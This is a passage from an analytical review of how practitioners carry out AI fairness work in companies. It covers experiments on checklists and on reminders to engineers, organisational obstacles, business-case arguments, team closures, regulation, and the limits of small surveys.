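For the hospital model, a general checklist item might be "Has the team considered which groups could get worse results?" An adapted item might require the team to record the share of returning patients that the model misses, separately for men and women, and the name of the person who checked it. The adapted item is much harder to tick without doing any work. But whoever rewrites a list can also remove the awkward questions, and a team with a deadline may be tempted to do that. Having someone outside the team approve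 any deletions would help.

Studies of this kind show that people use checklists and find some of them helpful, but only an experiment or a very careful comparison could show whether using a checklist makes a product treat people more fairly.

### Codes, reminders and technical advice

Controlled experiments are rare in this field, and one of the clearest results comes from a 2018 test of the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 11 short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Telling participants to consider the code had no observed effect on their decisions compared with a control group. The scenarios were hypothetical and covered software ethics in general, and a code that an employer enforces might have more effect than one that people only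 read. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a company can change its products by publishing principles.

In the most informative experiment, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020, *Biased Programmers?*) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers each to build a model that predicted people's mathematics scores from the kind of biographical facts that appear on a job application. Each model then made predictions for 20,000 new people, about 8.2 million predictions in all. These people had taken a standard international test of adult skills, so the researchers knew their true scores.

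Roughly 80% of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a research university, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers with more experience. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

| Group | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased | None |
| Better data | Without the selection problem | None |
| Reminder | Biased | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
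| Reminder and advice | Biased | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting the data |

The data had a realistic selection bias, meaning the people in it weren't representative of everyone the model would judge. A company has this problem if it has performance records only for people it hired. Within each group, the researchers also varied how much engineers could gain from doing well.

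Better data helped most, and the researchers concluded that biased data causes most biased predictions. About a third of the benefit came from engineers working more hours and responding more strongly to incentives when they had better data. Extra work probably seems more worthwhile when better data makes it more likely to improve the results. This fits the view of practitioners in the 2019 study who saw data as the best place to intervene. It also suggests that companies that pay for better data may get more careful work.

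The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their variance and not their bias. The difference matters for fairness:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a woman's true score is 260, and three engineers' models predict 220, 250 and 280. The predictions average 250, so the bias is −10. The average squared error is 700, of which 100 comes from the bias and 600 from the spread of the predictions. After a reminder, the engineers work more carefully and their models predict 240, 250 and 260. The error falls to about 167 because the predictions vary less, but they still underestimate her by 10 on average. If the models do the same to women in general and not to men, the fairness issue remains.

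Engineers who understood the technical advice did reduce bias, but most didn't understand it, and their models turned out worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The engineers who understood the advice may simply have been better programmers, so their success doesn't prove that the advice would work for everyone once explained. Cowgill and colleagues gave engineers a paper on correcting data, not a toolkit, but the methods in a toolkit also work when the person using them understands them. Together with the think-aloud study, the experiment suggests that handing out a toolkit without teaching people when to use each method may achieve little, and could make a model worse.

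The researchers also compared engineers by sex, ethnicity and their score on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low bias scores wrote less biased code. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment provides little evidence about those groups. However, men's errors tended to resemble other men's, so averaging a man's model with a woman's improved the predictions more than averaging two men's. Averaging two equally accurate models halves the variance of their errors if those errors are unrelated, but does nothing if they are identical. Mixed teams may therefore help because their members make different mistakes, rather than for the reason companies expect, but a team benefits only if it combines its members' work.

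Managers decide whether to use what engineers build, and the framing of a fairness problem can change that decision. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly showed business decision-makers different arguments about fairness in AI. Arguments that bias is inescapable led managers to abandon AI in favour of manual review, even when the AI reduced gender and racial gaps and engineers could have improved it further. Arguments that compared the AI with existing practice had the opposite effect.

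A practitioner who reports a toolkit's results can run into the same problem. If the hospital's managers hear only that the model misses 55% of returning men, they may well drop it. But if the staff who currently pick patients for extra care miss 70% of those men, dropping the model would leave more of them without help. The report should therefore include both figures, so the team has to measure how many of these men the staff miss without the model.

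## The organisational support practitioners say is missing

A team needs a few weeks, and a manager willing to grant them, to find out how many returning patients the hospital's staff miss without the model. Practitioners often have neither the time nor such a manager. Across interviews and surveys, they ask employers for much the same things: time to check a product before its release, more staff, training, a named person responsible for fairness, the authority to delay a launch, and credit for fairness work in performance reviews.

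In the 2019 survey by Holstein and colleagues, 21% of respondents said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", while 36% said "not at all". Most interviewees in the same study said their organisations didn't generally reward fairness work, and many did it in their own time.

A 2026 review by Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of 161 studies mention companies giving responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. This shows that the complaint is widespread and has lasted for years. But the figure counts papers rather than companies, and covers privacy and safety as well as fairness, so it doesn't measure what share of product teams neglect fairness.

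### Time before a launch, and the power to delay it

Sanna Ali and three other researchers interviewed ethics workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. The workers mostly found product teams friendly. Sam (a pseudonym) said nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

Ethics workers often saw a product only after its team had trained the model, when any change was disruptive. Suppose a team has 12 weeks to build a model, and collecting more data, retraining and testing again would take five weeks. The team can still launch on time if it learns in week 3 that a group is missing from the data, but if it learns at the end of week 11, the launch slips by four weeks and the person who pointed out the gap looks like the cause. Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought getting involved very early would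 remove most of the anger.

Giving teams time for fairness work doesn't help much if nobody has the authority to insist that they use it. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch. Interviewees wanted leaders to require reviews early in development and to let ethics staff order changes before release. A few worked at companies that already had a similar system, and they mostly liked it. At these companies, every product starts with an impact assessment, and a committee has to approve any "sensitive use".

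Other practitioners have asked for more. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop at a machine-learning conference where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to outside investors, to have a veto that no other consideration could override. This would solve Morgan's problem, but it could also block a flawed model that treats people better than the existing process does. Participants had chosen to attend because they cared about responsible AI, and managers might have raised this objection sooner.

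Ali and colleagues heard from one such manager. Siva, a director at a large technology company, bristled when they asked if he had ever consulted its fairness team. He said each team had its own standards and launch reviews, and fairness problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva may have been honestly reporting what his reviews found, because a launch review that doesn't compare groups won't find differences between them. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

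### Owners, staff and credit

In late 2019, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who did some work on responsible AI. Eleven did this work voluntarily, outside their official job, and 14 did it alone instead of in a team. Several companies had set up a full-time team only after volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were about to go live.

One interviewee said that raising algorithmic fairness at work led to the question "Whose job is this?" Naming an owner would answer it, but could also excuse everyone else from the work. Some product teams tried to hand all their fairness work to the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, even though only the product teams understood their models well enough to do it. It probably works better to name one person who decides whether a product is ready and leave the fairness checks to the team that built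 it.

Volunteers also had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews. Product teams typically track clicks, new users and how many customers leave, and fairness work may barely change those numbers. Suppose an engineer spends a month improving a product for a group that makes up 2% of its users, and satisfaction in that group rises from 60% to 80%. Overall satisfaction rises by 0.4 points (0.02 × 20). A colleague who spends the month raising satisfaction among all the other users by one point adds 0.98 points, and looks more than twice as productive.

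Dave, an ethics worker in Ali's study, was once told that getting the chief executive to include fairness among the company's headline targets, or "North Star" metrics, would change everything. Deng and colleagues cite a small sign of movement in this direction: recent studies in which documenting a model's performance counted towards some practitioners' own targets. This rewards people for recording a problem, but not necessarily for fixing it.

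The review also describes responsible AI teams as severely understaffed and particularly short of designers, user researchers and policy specialists. Companies tend to assign engineers to building models first, which leaves few to test them for fairness. Staff compensate by working beyond their formal roles, which many studies identify as a major cause of burnout.

The accounts of stress are convincing but hard to generalise from, and they don't show whether fairness staff burn out more often than other people in the industry. Dave started the AI ethics work at one company but left because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have to become a whistleblower without any protection. Ayesha, a woman of colour, said that the people most invested in this work tend to belong to marginalised groups, so the strain and career risk fall heavily on them. A few of Rakova's interviewees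 also described stress, and some had left their organisations by October 2020. The researchers don't say why they left, and the pandemic had begun in the meantime.

Frequent reorganisations make fairness work harder. James, an intern at a big technology company, had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects people had already tried. Ethics workers with little formal authority depend on colleagues who know and trust them, and a reorganisation can suddenly separate them from those colleagues.

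### Getting different roles to work together

Fairness work needs people who understand the model and people who understand its users, and few people understand both. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, studied how people in different roles work together on fairness. They held 17 interviews and five workshops with a total of 23 practitioners from 17 companies, all of whom had experience of this kind of collaboration.

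Data scientists and engineers tended to judge a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers knew what customers complained about but not how to turn a complaint into a test. Participants spent a lot of effort connecting the two groups, which the researchers call "bridging". One product manager turned regular staff meetings into "co-evaluation meetings", where the whole team discussed what the model's false alarms and missed cases would mean in each use of the product. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user researchers to write a glossary that explained fairness metrics through real situations. Others ran hackathons, because engineers already enjoyed them.

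Participants also attached fairness to things their companies already took seriously, which the researchers call "piggybacking". One data scientist had written a checklist about racial bias, but the company rejected it several times. Every product team already had to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before a launch. The data scientist's group persuaded the privacy team to add some fairness questions to it, so the group didn't have to persuade product teams to fill in another form. People from other teams then began getting in touch because they wanted to work on fairness too.

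The data scientist doubted that this could last without more resources from senior leaders, and wanted to look more closely at where privacy and fairness conflict. That seems wise, because a privacy reviewer will usually be pleased that a team holds no data on ethnicity, while a fairness reviewer would want to know how the team had checked for ethnic bias without it. If a privacy specialist reads both answers, they may not notice the fairness problem.

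Practitioners also piggybacked on engineers' respect for numbers. The product manager who ran the co-evaluation meetings scored models from 1 to 10 and gave a low score to any model that came without a fairness analysis. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the manager said. Such a score gets attention, but it can reward a team for doing a fairness analysis regardless of what it found. A second product manager found that numbers from a fairness toolkit made conversations with data scientists much easier, but admitted that the numbers lost many of the nuances.

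Some practitioners said that leaders usually overlooked their work on fairness. One of them, a machine-learning engineer at a small start-up, wrote a crash course in her spare time because colleagues kept asking her the same questions about fairness. She sometimes made several major revisions in a week to keep up with new research, and the course became standard material for new employees. When a user researcher or designer on another team tried to schedule a second fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer last time. Most of the participants' organisations left fairness out of annual evaluations.

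The crash course filled a gap that exists across the industry. In a separate review of more than 120 papers, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lack the necessary expertise and training. They recommend regular training for each role and mentoring on the job, which would mean that a single enthusiast no longer had to teach everyone else in the evenings.

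### Small companies

Most of this evidence comes from large companies. Nine of the 17 companies in the 2023 study had at least 25,000 employees, and only three had fewer than 250. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) argues that researchers study big technology companies and universities because they are easier to reach, and so overlook start-ups, companies outside the technology industry and the public sector.

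A study based on 17 interviews found that practitioners outside big companies had many of the same technical and ethical difficulties as those inside them, but with less money, less experience in machine learning and more trouble hiring. They also had no in-house researchers, and their companies were more likely to fail. The conflict between privacy and growth was one of the study's six main themes.

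The same fairness check takes up a larger share of a small company's engineering time. If it takes one engineer a week, a start-up with five engineers gives up 20% of that week's engineering, while a company with 500 gives up 0.2%. A start-up that will run out of money in three months may reasonably worry less about a lawsuit in two years, because it may not survive that long. Deng and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which people at small businesses and start-ups recognised the importance of checking for bias but had little room to do it because of the pressure to survive. The reviewers regard it as an open question how such companies could sustain clear responsibility for fairness.

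The crash course suggests that small companies can sometimes change faster. But the start-up involved sold advice on responsible AI, so its employees needed to understand fairness to do their ordinary work.

### Writing fairness into the product's requirements

Boufaied and colleagues asked their 26 interviewees how they weighed fairness against deadlines, performance and new features. A data science manager with nine years' experience said that "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement, it would be deprioritized." A product requirement is something the product must do before the team can call it finished.

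A usable requirement for the captioning software that mistook female doctors for nurses might be that its recognition rates for clearly identifiable female and male doctors differ by no more than 3 percentage points, on at least 1,000 pictures of each. "Captions should be fair" is too vague to hold anyone to. If the software fails, the team adds the failure to the same list as its other unfinished tasks and makes a named person responsible for it. The team can still release the product, but someone has to decide to do so despite the failure. The manager's team did part of this by putting fairness into its planning templates and recording everything in its task-tracking software.

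Most interviewees left fairness out of decisions about deadlines, performance and ease of use, and many put features first. One AI researcher called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". A software project manager said priorities basically depended on what the client required, so a client could presumably make fairness a higher priority by writing it into the contract.

A minority said fairness came first, and two would extend a deadline for it. One of the two, a consultant, defined fairness as feeding a model fair and unbiased data, which isn't the same as checking whether the finished product treats groups equally. Another participant thought a model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. So the answers don't reliably show how many of these people would delay a release because of a gap between groups. The sample also included a professor and several researchers, who may not have the usual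 product deadlines. Still, the manager's point fits what happened with the privacy form. When a fairness check is part of something the team already has to complete, nobody has to argue for it again with each product.

### How practitioners win support

Deng and colleagues found four main arguments that practitioners use, or think would work, to get support from their teams and leaders.

One way to support practitioners is to make fairness work easier. Researchers recommend tools that fit into a team's normal routine and explain which metric suits which situation. These tools help when time is short, but a quicker check can also be shallower. Some practitioners, for example, ran every metric in a toolkit without knowing what the numbers meant.

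Another is to appeal to reputation and long-term profit. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Others argued that it is much cheaper to fix a product before launch than after. Kate, who had worked in ethics roles at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, and instead told the teams she was there to help them make a better product, which everyone could support.

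This argument fails when managers demand proof. James's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down to prevent harm. That meant predicting the future, and he never saw convincing evidence while he was there.

Customer demand is more immediate. The review cites two recent studies in which work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it. But the customer is often not the person at risk. When an employer buys hiring software, the applicants whom the software ranks unfairly can't pressure the vendor by cancelling a contract.

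The last argument is regulation, which Ali's interviewees agreed would make leaders take the work seriously, especially if it came with fines. Regulation could also settle questions that practitioners can't. When one interviewee recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked for the threshold ("Is it 80%? 85%?"), and often no law or standard provided one. Some interviewees worried about rules that would suit some products but harm others, such as requiring every platform to collect demographic data. The review found that companies often start writing policies and hiring staff when they expect a law, before it exists.

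However, regulation doesn't guarantee good fairness work. The review describes studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply. Organisations there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

### The objection to the business case

Many practitioners in the reviewed studies thought arguments about profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change. Some companies had adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, and others followed ethical practices only when they suited the business.

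This can happen even when managers are sincere. In an invented example, a company finds that its chatbot occasionally insults people and that its speech recogniser works badly for speakers with a certain accent. Each problem would cost $40,000 to fix, and either would cost the company $1 million in lost business if it reached the news.

| | Insulting chatbot | Poor speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
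| People affected | 100 | 20,000 |
| Chance of bad publicity | 10% | 1% |
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of the fix | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Worth fixing, on the business case | Yes | No |

When a company chooses fixes by their business case, it funds the one that protects itself, and 20,000 people are left with a product that doesn't work for them. The number of people affected matters only through its effect on publicity.

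People usually reply that without a business case nobody would fund either fix, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Most organisations in Rakova's study acted only under outside pressure, such as from the media or regulators, and the data scientist with the checklist got nowhere by asking for it directly. Some business scholars cited in the review go further and argue that the long-term financial value of responsible AI should be a core part of a company's strategy.

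Both sides can be right, because the business case depends on how much it costs a company to ignore a problem, and a law can change that. If the company also faced a 5% chance of a $1 million fine over its speech recogniser, the expected loss would rise to $60,000 and the fix would be worth paying for. But if the law punishes only companies that lack a written fairness assessment, and an assessment costs $5,000, the company will buy one and leave the recogniser as it is.

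Deng and colleagues point to a precedent in American anti-discrimination law. According to the legal research they cite, the law led firms to set up human resources procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good conduct, even where little had changed in practice. They recommend that AI rules require companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. A practitioner who needs money this quarter should probably still make the business case, since it is often the only argument available. But the business case is a poor guide to which problems matter most, especially when the people affected are few or cannot tell that the product is failing them.

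### Team closures and government policy

Companies have created and closed responsible AI teams over the same few years. The 2026 review reports that studies published since 2023 describe a growing number of dedicated jobs, committees and internal policies, although many of the jobs remain insecure. Twitter cut almost its entire machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. The team's leader, Rumman Chowdhury, had been one of Rakova's co-authors. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had already shrunk from about 30 people to seven. Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI. In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI work.

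These reports document lost or relocated jobs, but not what happened to the products. Moving specialists into product teams could help, since the recommender-system developers interviewed in 2022 complained that their fairness teams usually got involved after release. But it could equally give the specialists launch deadlines of their own and leave them no time for fairness work.

In the United States, federal policy turned against some of this work in 2025. An executive order in April directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing the rules on disparate impact, or discrimination through seemingly neutral practices. The order weakens the argument that a biased model will get a company into trouble with federal regulators, but it didn't repeal the underlying statutes, and people can still sue. In July, the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* directed agencies to buy only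 large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. It applies only to federal purchases and doesn't forbid companies to compare error rates between groups.

Some direct evidence suggests that the political climate has affected fairness work. Wired reported in March 2025 that the US standards agency had removed "AI fairness" from the tasks it set for outside researchers working with its AI Safety Institute, and had added reducing "ideological bias". In the interviews with model developers from September 2025, one person said their company was playing down bias because of the political climate. That is only one account, and the claim that companies in general now test less for fairness is still conjecture.

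A change of vocabulary wouldn't show that a company is doing less fairness work. Kate was avoiding the word "fairness" years before the order so that more of the work would get done. A company that now calls the same tests quality control may be doing as much as before, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

The EU has postponed its AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. An amendment this year moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Companies often prepare for a law before it applies, so the delay could give practitioners time to build proper tests, or give their managers a reason to fund something else first. No study has yet measured which is happening.

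## What has changed since 2019, and how far the studies can be trusted

Deng and colleagues see progress in the 161 studies they reviewed, despite postponed laws and disbanded teams. They say practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI, companies have created jobs for it, and many teams now test for fairness routinely instead of waiting for a public complaint.

### The evidence for progress

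The claim that practitioners have become more aware of fairness has the best support. In 2019, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* concluded that academic debate about AI ethics didn't seem to have affected industry yet. Developers thought of harm mainly as physical injury and ignored wider effects on society. Deng and colleagues found that many participants in studies up to 2022 hadn't considered fairness relevant to their work until a researcher brought it up. In more recent studies, even people with no formal responsibility for fairness can usually explain why it matters. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* also describes growing awareness and a continuing need for support from managers. But developers can learn from the news that AI may be biased without ever comparing how a system performs for different groups.

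The evidence that testing has become routine is weaker because, like the evidence for growing toolkit use, it mostly compares different people. Deng and colleagues cite several studies for established testing procedures, including one in which Smith and colleagues interviewed specialists in fairness or recommender systems. Holstein and colleagues had interviewed ordinary product teams. Specialists are likely to have testing procedures in any year, so comparing the two studies exaggerates the change. When Boufaied and colleagues interviewed people in more varied roles, most still left fairness out of decisions about deadlines and performance.

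The reviewers are more cautious about evidence that fairness has become less important to practitioners. Two surveys from 2022 and 2023 put fairness among practitioners' higher priorities, while two from 2024 and 2025 put it below concerns such as reliability and safety. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to who took part and in what setting. That is sensible, but such differences could also explain the rising awareness that some surveys show.

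### What 21 answers can show

*Technical challenges and perception* (Oldfield, 2023) repeated the 2019 survey to find out what had improved by 2022. Oldfield advertised it to more than 2,000 people, approached over 100 directly and received 21 responses. She ran no statistical tests. In the table, every 2019 figure except the first covers only people who saw the question.

| What respondents reported | 2019 survey | Oldfield |
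|---|---|---|
| Team gives fairness high priority | 21% | 45% |
| Team considers fairness when collecting data | 58% | 50% |
| Want tools to link data collectors and model developers | 52% | 60% |
| Want help with how much data particular groups need | 66% | 65% |
| Want warnings of a fix's side effects | 71% | 11% |

The 45% figure probably represents 9 people out of 20, with one of the 21 participants skipping the question, since no whole number out of 21 gives 45%. Even if those 20 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 22 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 67%. The apparent rise since 2019 is 24 points, barely more than that margin.

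The sample wasn't random, since only about 1% of the people Oldfield advertised to took part. Suppose that 21% of the full group gave fairness high priority, as in 2019, and that they were three times as likely as the rest to fill in a survey about it. They would make up 44% of the respondents (0.63 ÷ 1.42), so the share would seem to have doubled even though it hadn't changed. Company size may have had the opposite effect. Half the respondents worked at companies with fewer than 250 employees, which tend to have less time for fairness work, whereas the 2019 survey reached many people at very large companies.

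The 11% is odd, because demand for other kinds of help barely changed. It represents one or two people, but the small sample alone doesn't explain it. If 71% of practitioners still wanted such warnings, a random group of nine would include one or none of them only about once in 3,000 tries. Oldfield suggests that practitioners may have bigger worries, or that tools for this may now exist, which is unlikely because the 2026 review describes no tool that forecasts how users will react to a fix. A difference in who saw the question, or a mistake in counting the answers, would explain the figure at least as well.

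Some practitioners declined the first survey because their company might not like their answers, but agreed to take Oldfield's second survey, on perceptions of AI, which included similar questions. Of the 19 or so AI practitioners who answered the second survey, 84% said they considered fairness when developing products. That is higher than we might expect if people who fear their employer's reaction have worse things to report. But some of these respondents hadn't refused the first survey, and the questions weren't identical, so it isn't clear which way the refusals skewed the results.

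Oldfield's figures don't establish her conclusion that companies prioritise fairness mainly to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, because respondents could give several reasons and the figures don't show which mattered most. Fear clearly played a part, since 68% didn't want to break the law and 58% wanted to avoid a public relations disaster. However, 60% also mentioned a sense of ethical responsibility, and 95% wanted to improve their products.

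Deng and colleagues cite Oldfield's survey as a sign that practitioners are giving fairness more priority. Oldfield wrote that her results could indicate this, but she concluded overall that "very little has changed". The survey had 21 self-selected responses, so it can't establish either claim.

### Asking the same people twice

Interviewing the same people again is a better way to detect change. Vaast (2025), in *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, studied how AI developers handle decisions with reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action, using 55 interviews from 2020 and 43 from 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, 26 practitioners took part both times. They felt that people in the field had come to treat AI ethics as more important, regardless of how much responsible AI work they had done themselves.

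Because the same developers took part in each round, the change can't come from one round attracting keener volunteers. It could still come from their careers, since some may have moved within those three years into senior jobs where ethics comes up more often. Anyone who had left the industry in frustration would also have been harder to interview again. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had also made AI ethics a common news topic. Vaast's interviews are good evidence that these developers noticed a change around them, but they can't show whether anyone's products became fairer.

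### Which way the biases push

Holstein and colleagues recruited through contacts and from teams already in the news, which favours people who care about fairness, so their study likely overstates how much the average practitioner wants help. It probably also overstates how much the average team does about fairness, which makes some of its bleakest findings more convincing. If few respondents to a survey on fairness had fairness metrics on their teams, such metrics were probably even rarer on other teams.

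People tend to make themselves look good when they report on their own work. Practitioners have a reason to say that their team considers fairness, and to blame deadlines or managers rather than their own lack of interest when asked why it doesn't do more. Complaints about time and authority are too common and detailed to be mere excuses, but interviews probably make indifference look rarer than it is.

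Fear of exposure makes published accounts milder. Oldfield quotes the 2019 researchers as saying that their contacts often had "strong fears" that the press would learn which team or company had taken part. Some researchers also let participants check material before publication, as Su and colleagues did with their scenes about tech workers. This prevents misquotation, but it also lets them remove whatever might embarrass them or their employer.

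About 20% of the papers in the 2026 review have authors who work in industry, and five of the nine reviewers are at Microsoft Research. Company researchers can reach teams that outsiders can't, but they may find it harder to publish results that damage their employer. They may also be more likely to notice needs that their own work can meet. Miro Dudík and Hanna Wallach, two of the five researchers behind the 2019 study, co-wrote a 2020 paper on Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit. This doesn't discredit the finding that practitioners wanted tools, since asking people what they need is a sensible way to decide what to build. But the finding would be more convincing if researchers with no toolkit of their own had seen the same demand in a large sample.

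Few participants came from outside the West, and only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia. The share with American participants is uncertain, because Deng and colleagues give it as about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Several studies of Asian practitioners found enthusiasm for new technology and little concern about responsible AI, so Western samples probably overstate concern worldwide. Western samples can also miss other ideas of fairness. In a 2023 comparison that the reviewers describe, American tech workers worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese tech workers hoped it would narrow income gaps between regions. The reviewers class the Chinese view as low awareness, although it is also a view about fairness.

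Most of the studies are about older predictive systems, and Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study generative AI and the companies that develop the most advanced models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It is hard to guess whether these companies do more or less fairness testing than the ones already studied, because public attention may lead them to test more, while competition may leave them less time to do it.

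### What practitioners ask for and what they use

Practitioners asked for tools in 2019; they now have fairness toolkits, and many of their complaints are about time and authority. One of Malone-Gawu's interviewees was tired of raising fairness in meetings that always ended with performance targets and deadlines. Another described becoming "the conscience in the room". A respondent to Oldfield's survey worked on a small team that couldn't attract qualified people because it lacked big tech's funding.

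Practitioners may have misjudged what they needed. Stated interest is a poor guide to behaviour. For example, the volunteers in Madaio and colleagues' study dropped the subject between workshops.

But the complaints would also have shifted to other problems if the tools had been necessary all along. Suppose that none of 100 teams has a tool for checking fairness, 50 have the data for a check and 20 have the time. If data and time are unrelated, 10 teams have both. Once every team gets a tool, those 10 can run a check, and the other 90 complain about data or time. Judged by the number of complaints, the tool would seem to have failed, although the 10 teams couldn't have run their checks without it.

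Lack of time isn't a new complaint either, since many of the people interviewed in 2019 did fairness work in their own time. The survey asked respondents to rate many possible tools, so it produced a long list of tools they would like.

Practitioners also didn't quite get what they had asked for. More than 100 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe responsible AI tools and guidelines as too general for real products. Only 19 propose something designed for a particular application, industry or stage of development. A team that ignores a general toolkit might still use one designed for its product.

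### Where concerns get lost

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, argue that it is too simple to describe the problem as a gap between people's principles and their actions, as researchers often do. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. The pursuit of profit can explain why an ordinary technology company sets aside an ethical concern. But people in this field broadly share a commitment to tackling exploitation, so their different decisions need another explanation.

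Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which a concern can disappear:

1. Perception: someone has to recognise the problem. One interviewee looked for trafficking by linking visa, travel and financial records, but had almost nothing to say when asked about profiling by race or nationality.
2. Judgement: they have to decide that it matters enough. An intelligence specialist thought strict data protection hindered the fight against exploitation. Another person who worked with law enforcement thought human rights justified limits on identifying individuals, even though these made investigations harder.
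3. Action: they need the means to respond. A developer wanted to spend time with the people who would use a forced-labour tool, but the fellowship that supported the work provided neither the resources nor the mandate.
4. Materialisation: the response has to become part of the system and stay there. Some tools fell out of use after staff left.

One participant, who built tools for police and border agencies, raised a fairness concern that got through the first three stages. A system that prioritises only women and children can never rate a man as highly vulnerable. The participant developed a different model of vulnerability, but few people adopted it.

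Dividing the problem into stages is useful because concerns lost at different stages need different remedies. Ethics training might help someone who hasn't thought about profiling, but the developer on the fellowship, who already knew that users mattered, needed time and a mandate. The stages also explain how awareness could have risen since 2019 without much change in products, because awareness only gets a concern past the first stage.

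Some ethical decisions aren't visible in the finished product. One team was developing a screening tool for workers who might be exploited. Frontline staff supported adding photographs to tell apart people with similar names, but the team decided that photographs put workers at too much risk. An auditor examining the tool wouldn't know about this decision, so Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend recording the alternatives a team rejects.

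They also make the stronger claim that principles don't have a settled form before development begins, because people work out what a principle means as they build. Their interviews partly support this. The maker of a support chatbot took privacy to mean collecting as little data as possible, while the intelligence specialist took it to mean securing whatever the team had collected. But we need a standard from outside the project to say that the first interviewee overlooked profiling, and without one there would be no lost concern to explain. The four stages therefore divide the gap into parts more than they remove it.

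The researchers relied on what people told them and derived the stages from the same interviews, so they haven't tested whether the stages fit other fields. They also didn't interview any survivors of trafficking. The interviewee who said so little about profiling may have been cautious rather than unaware. Still, the developer on the fellowship lacked resources and authority, just as practitioners in companies say they do, even though profit was presumably not the obstacle there. So commercial pressure is probably not the only reason concerns aren't acted on.
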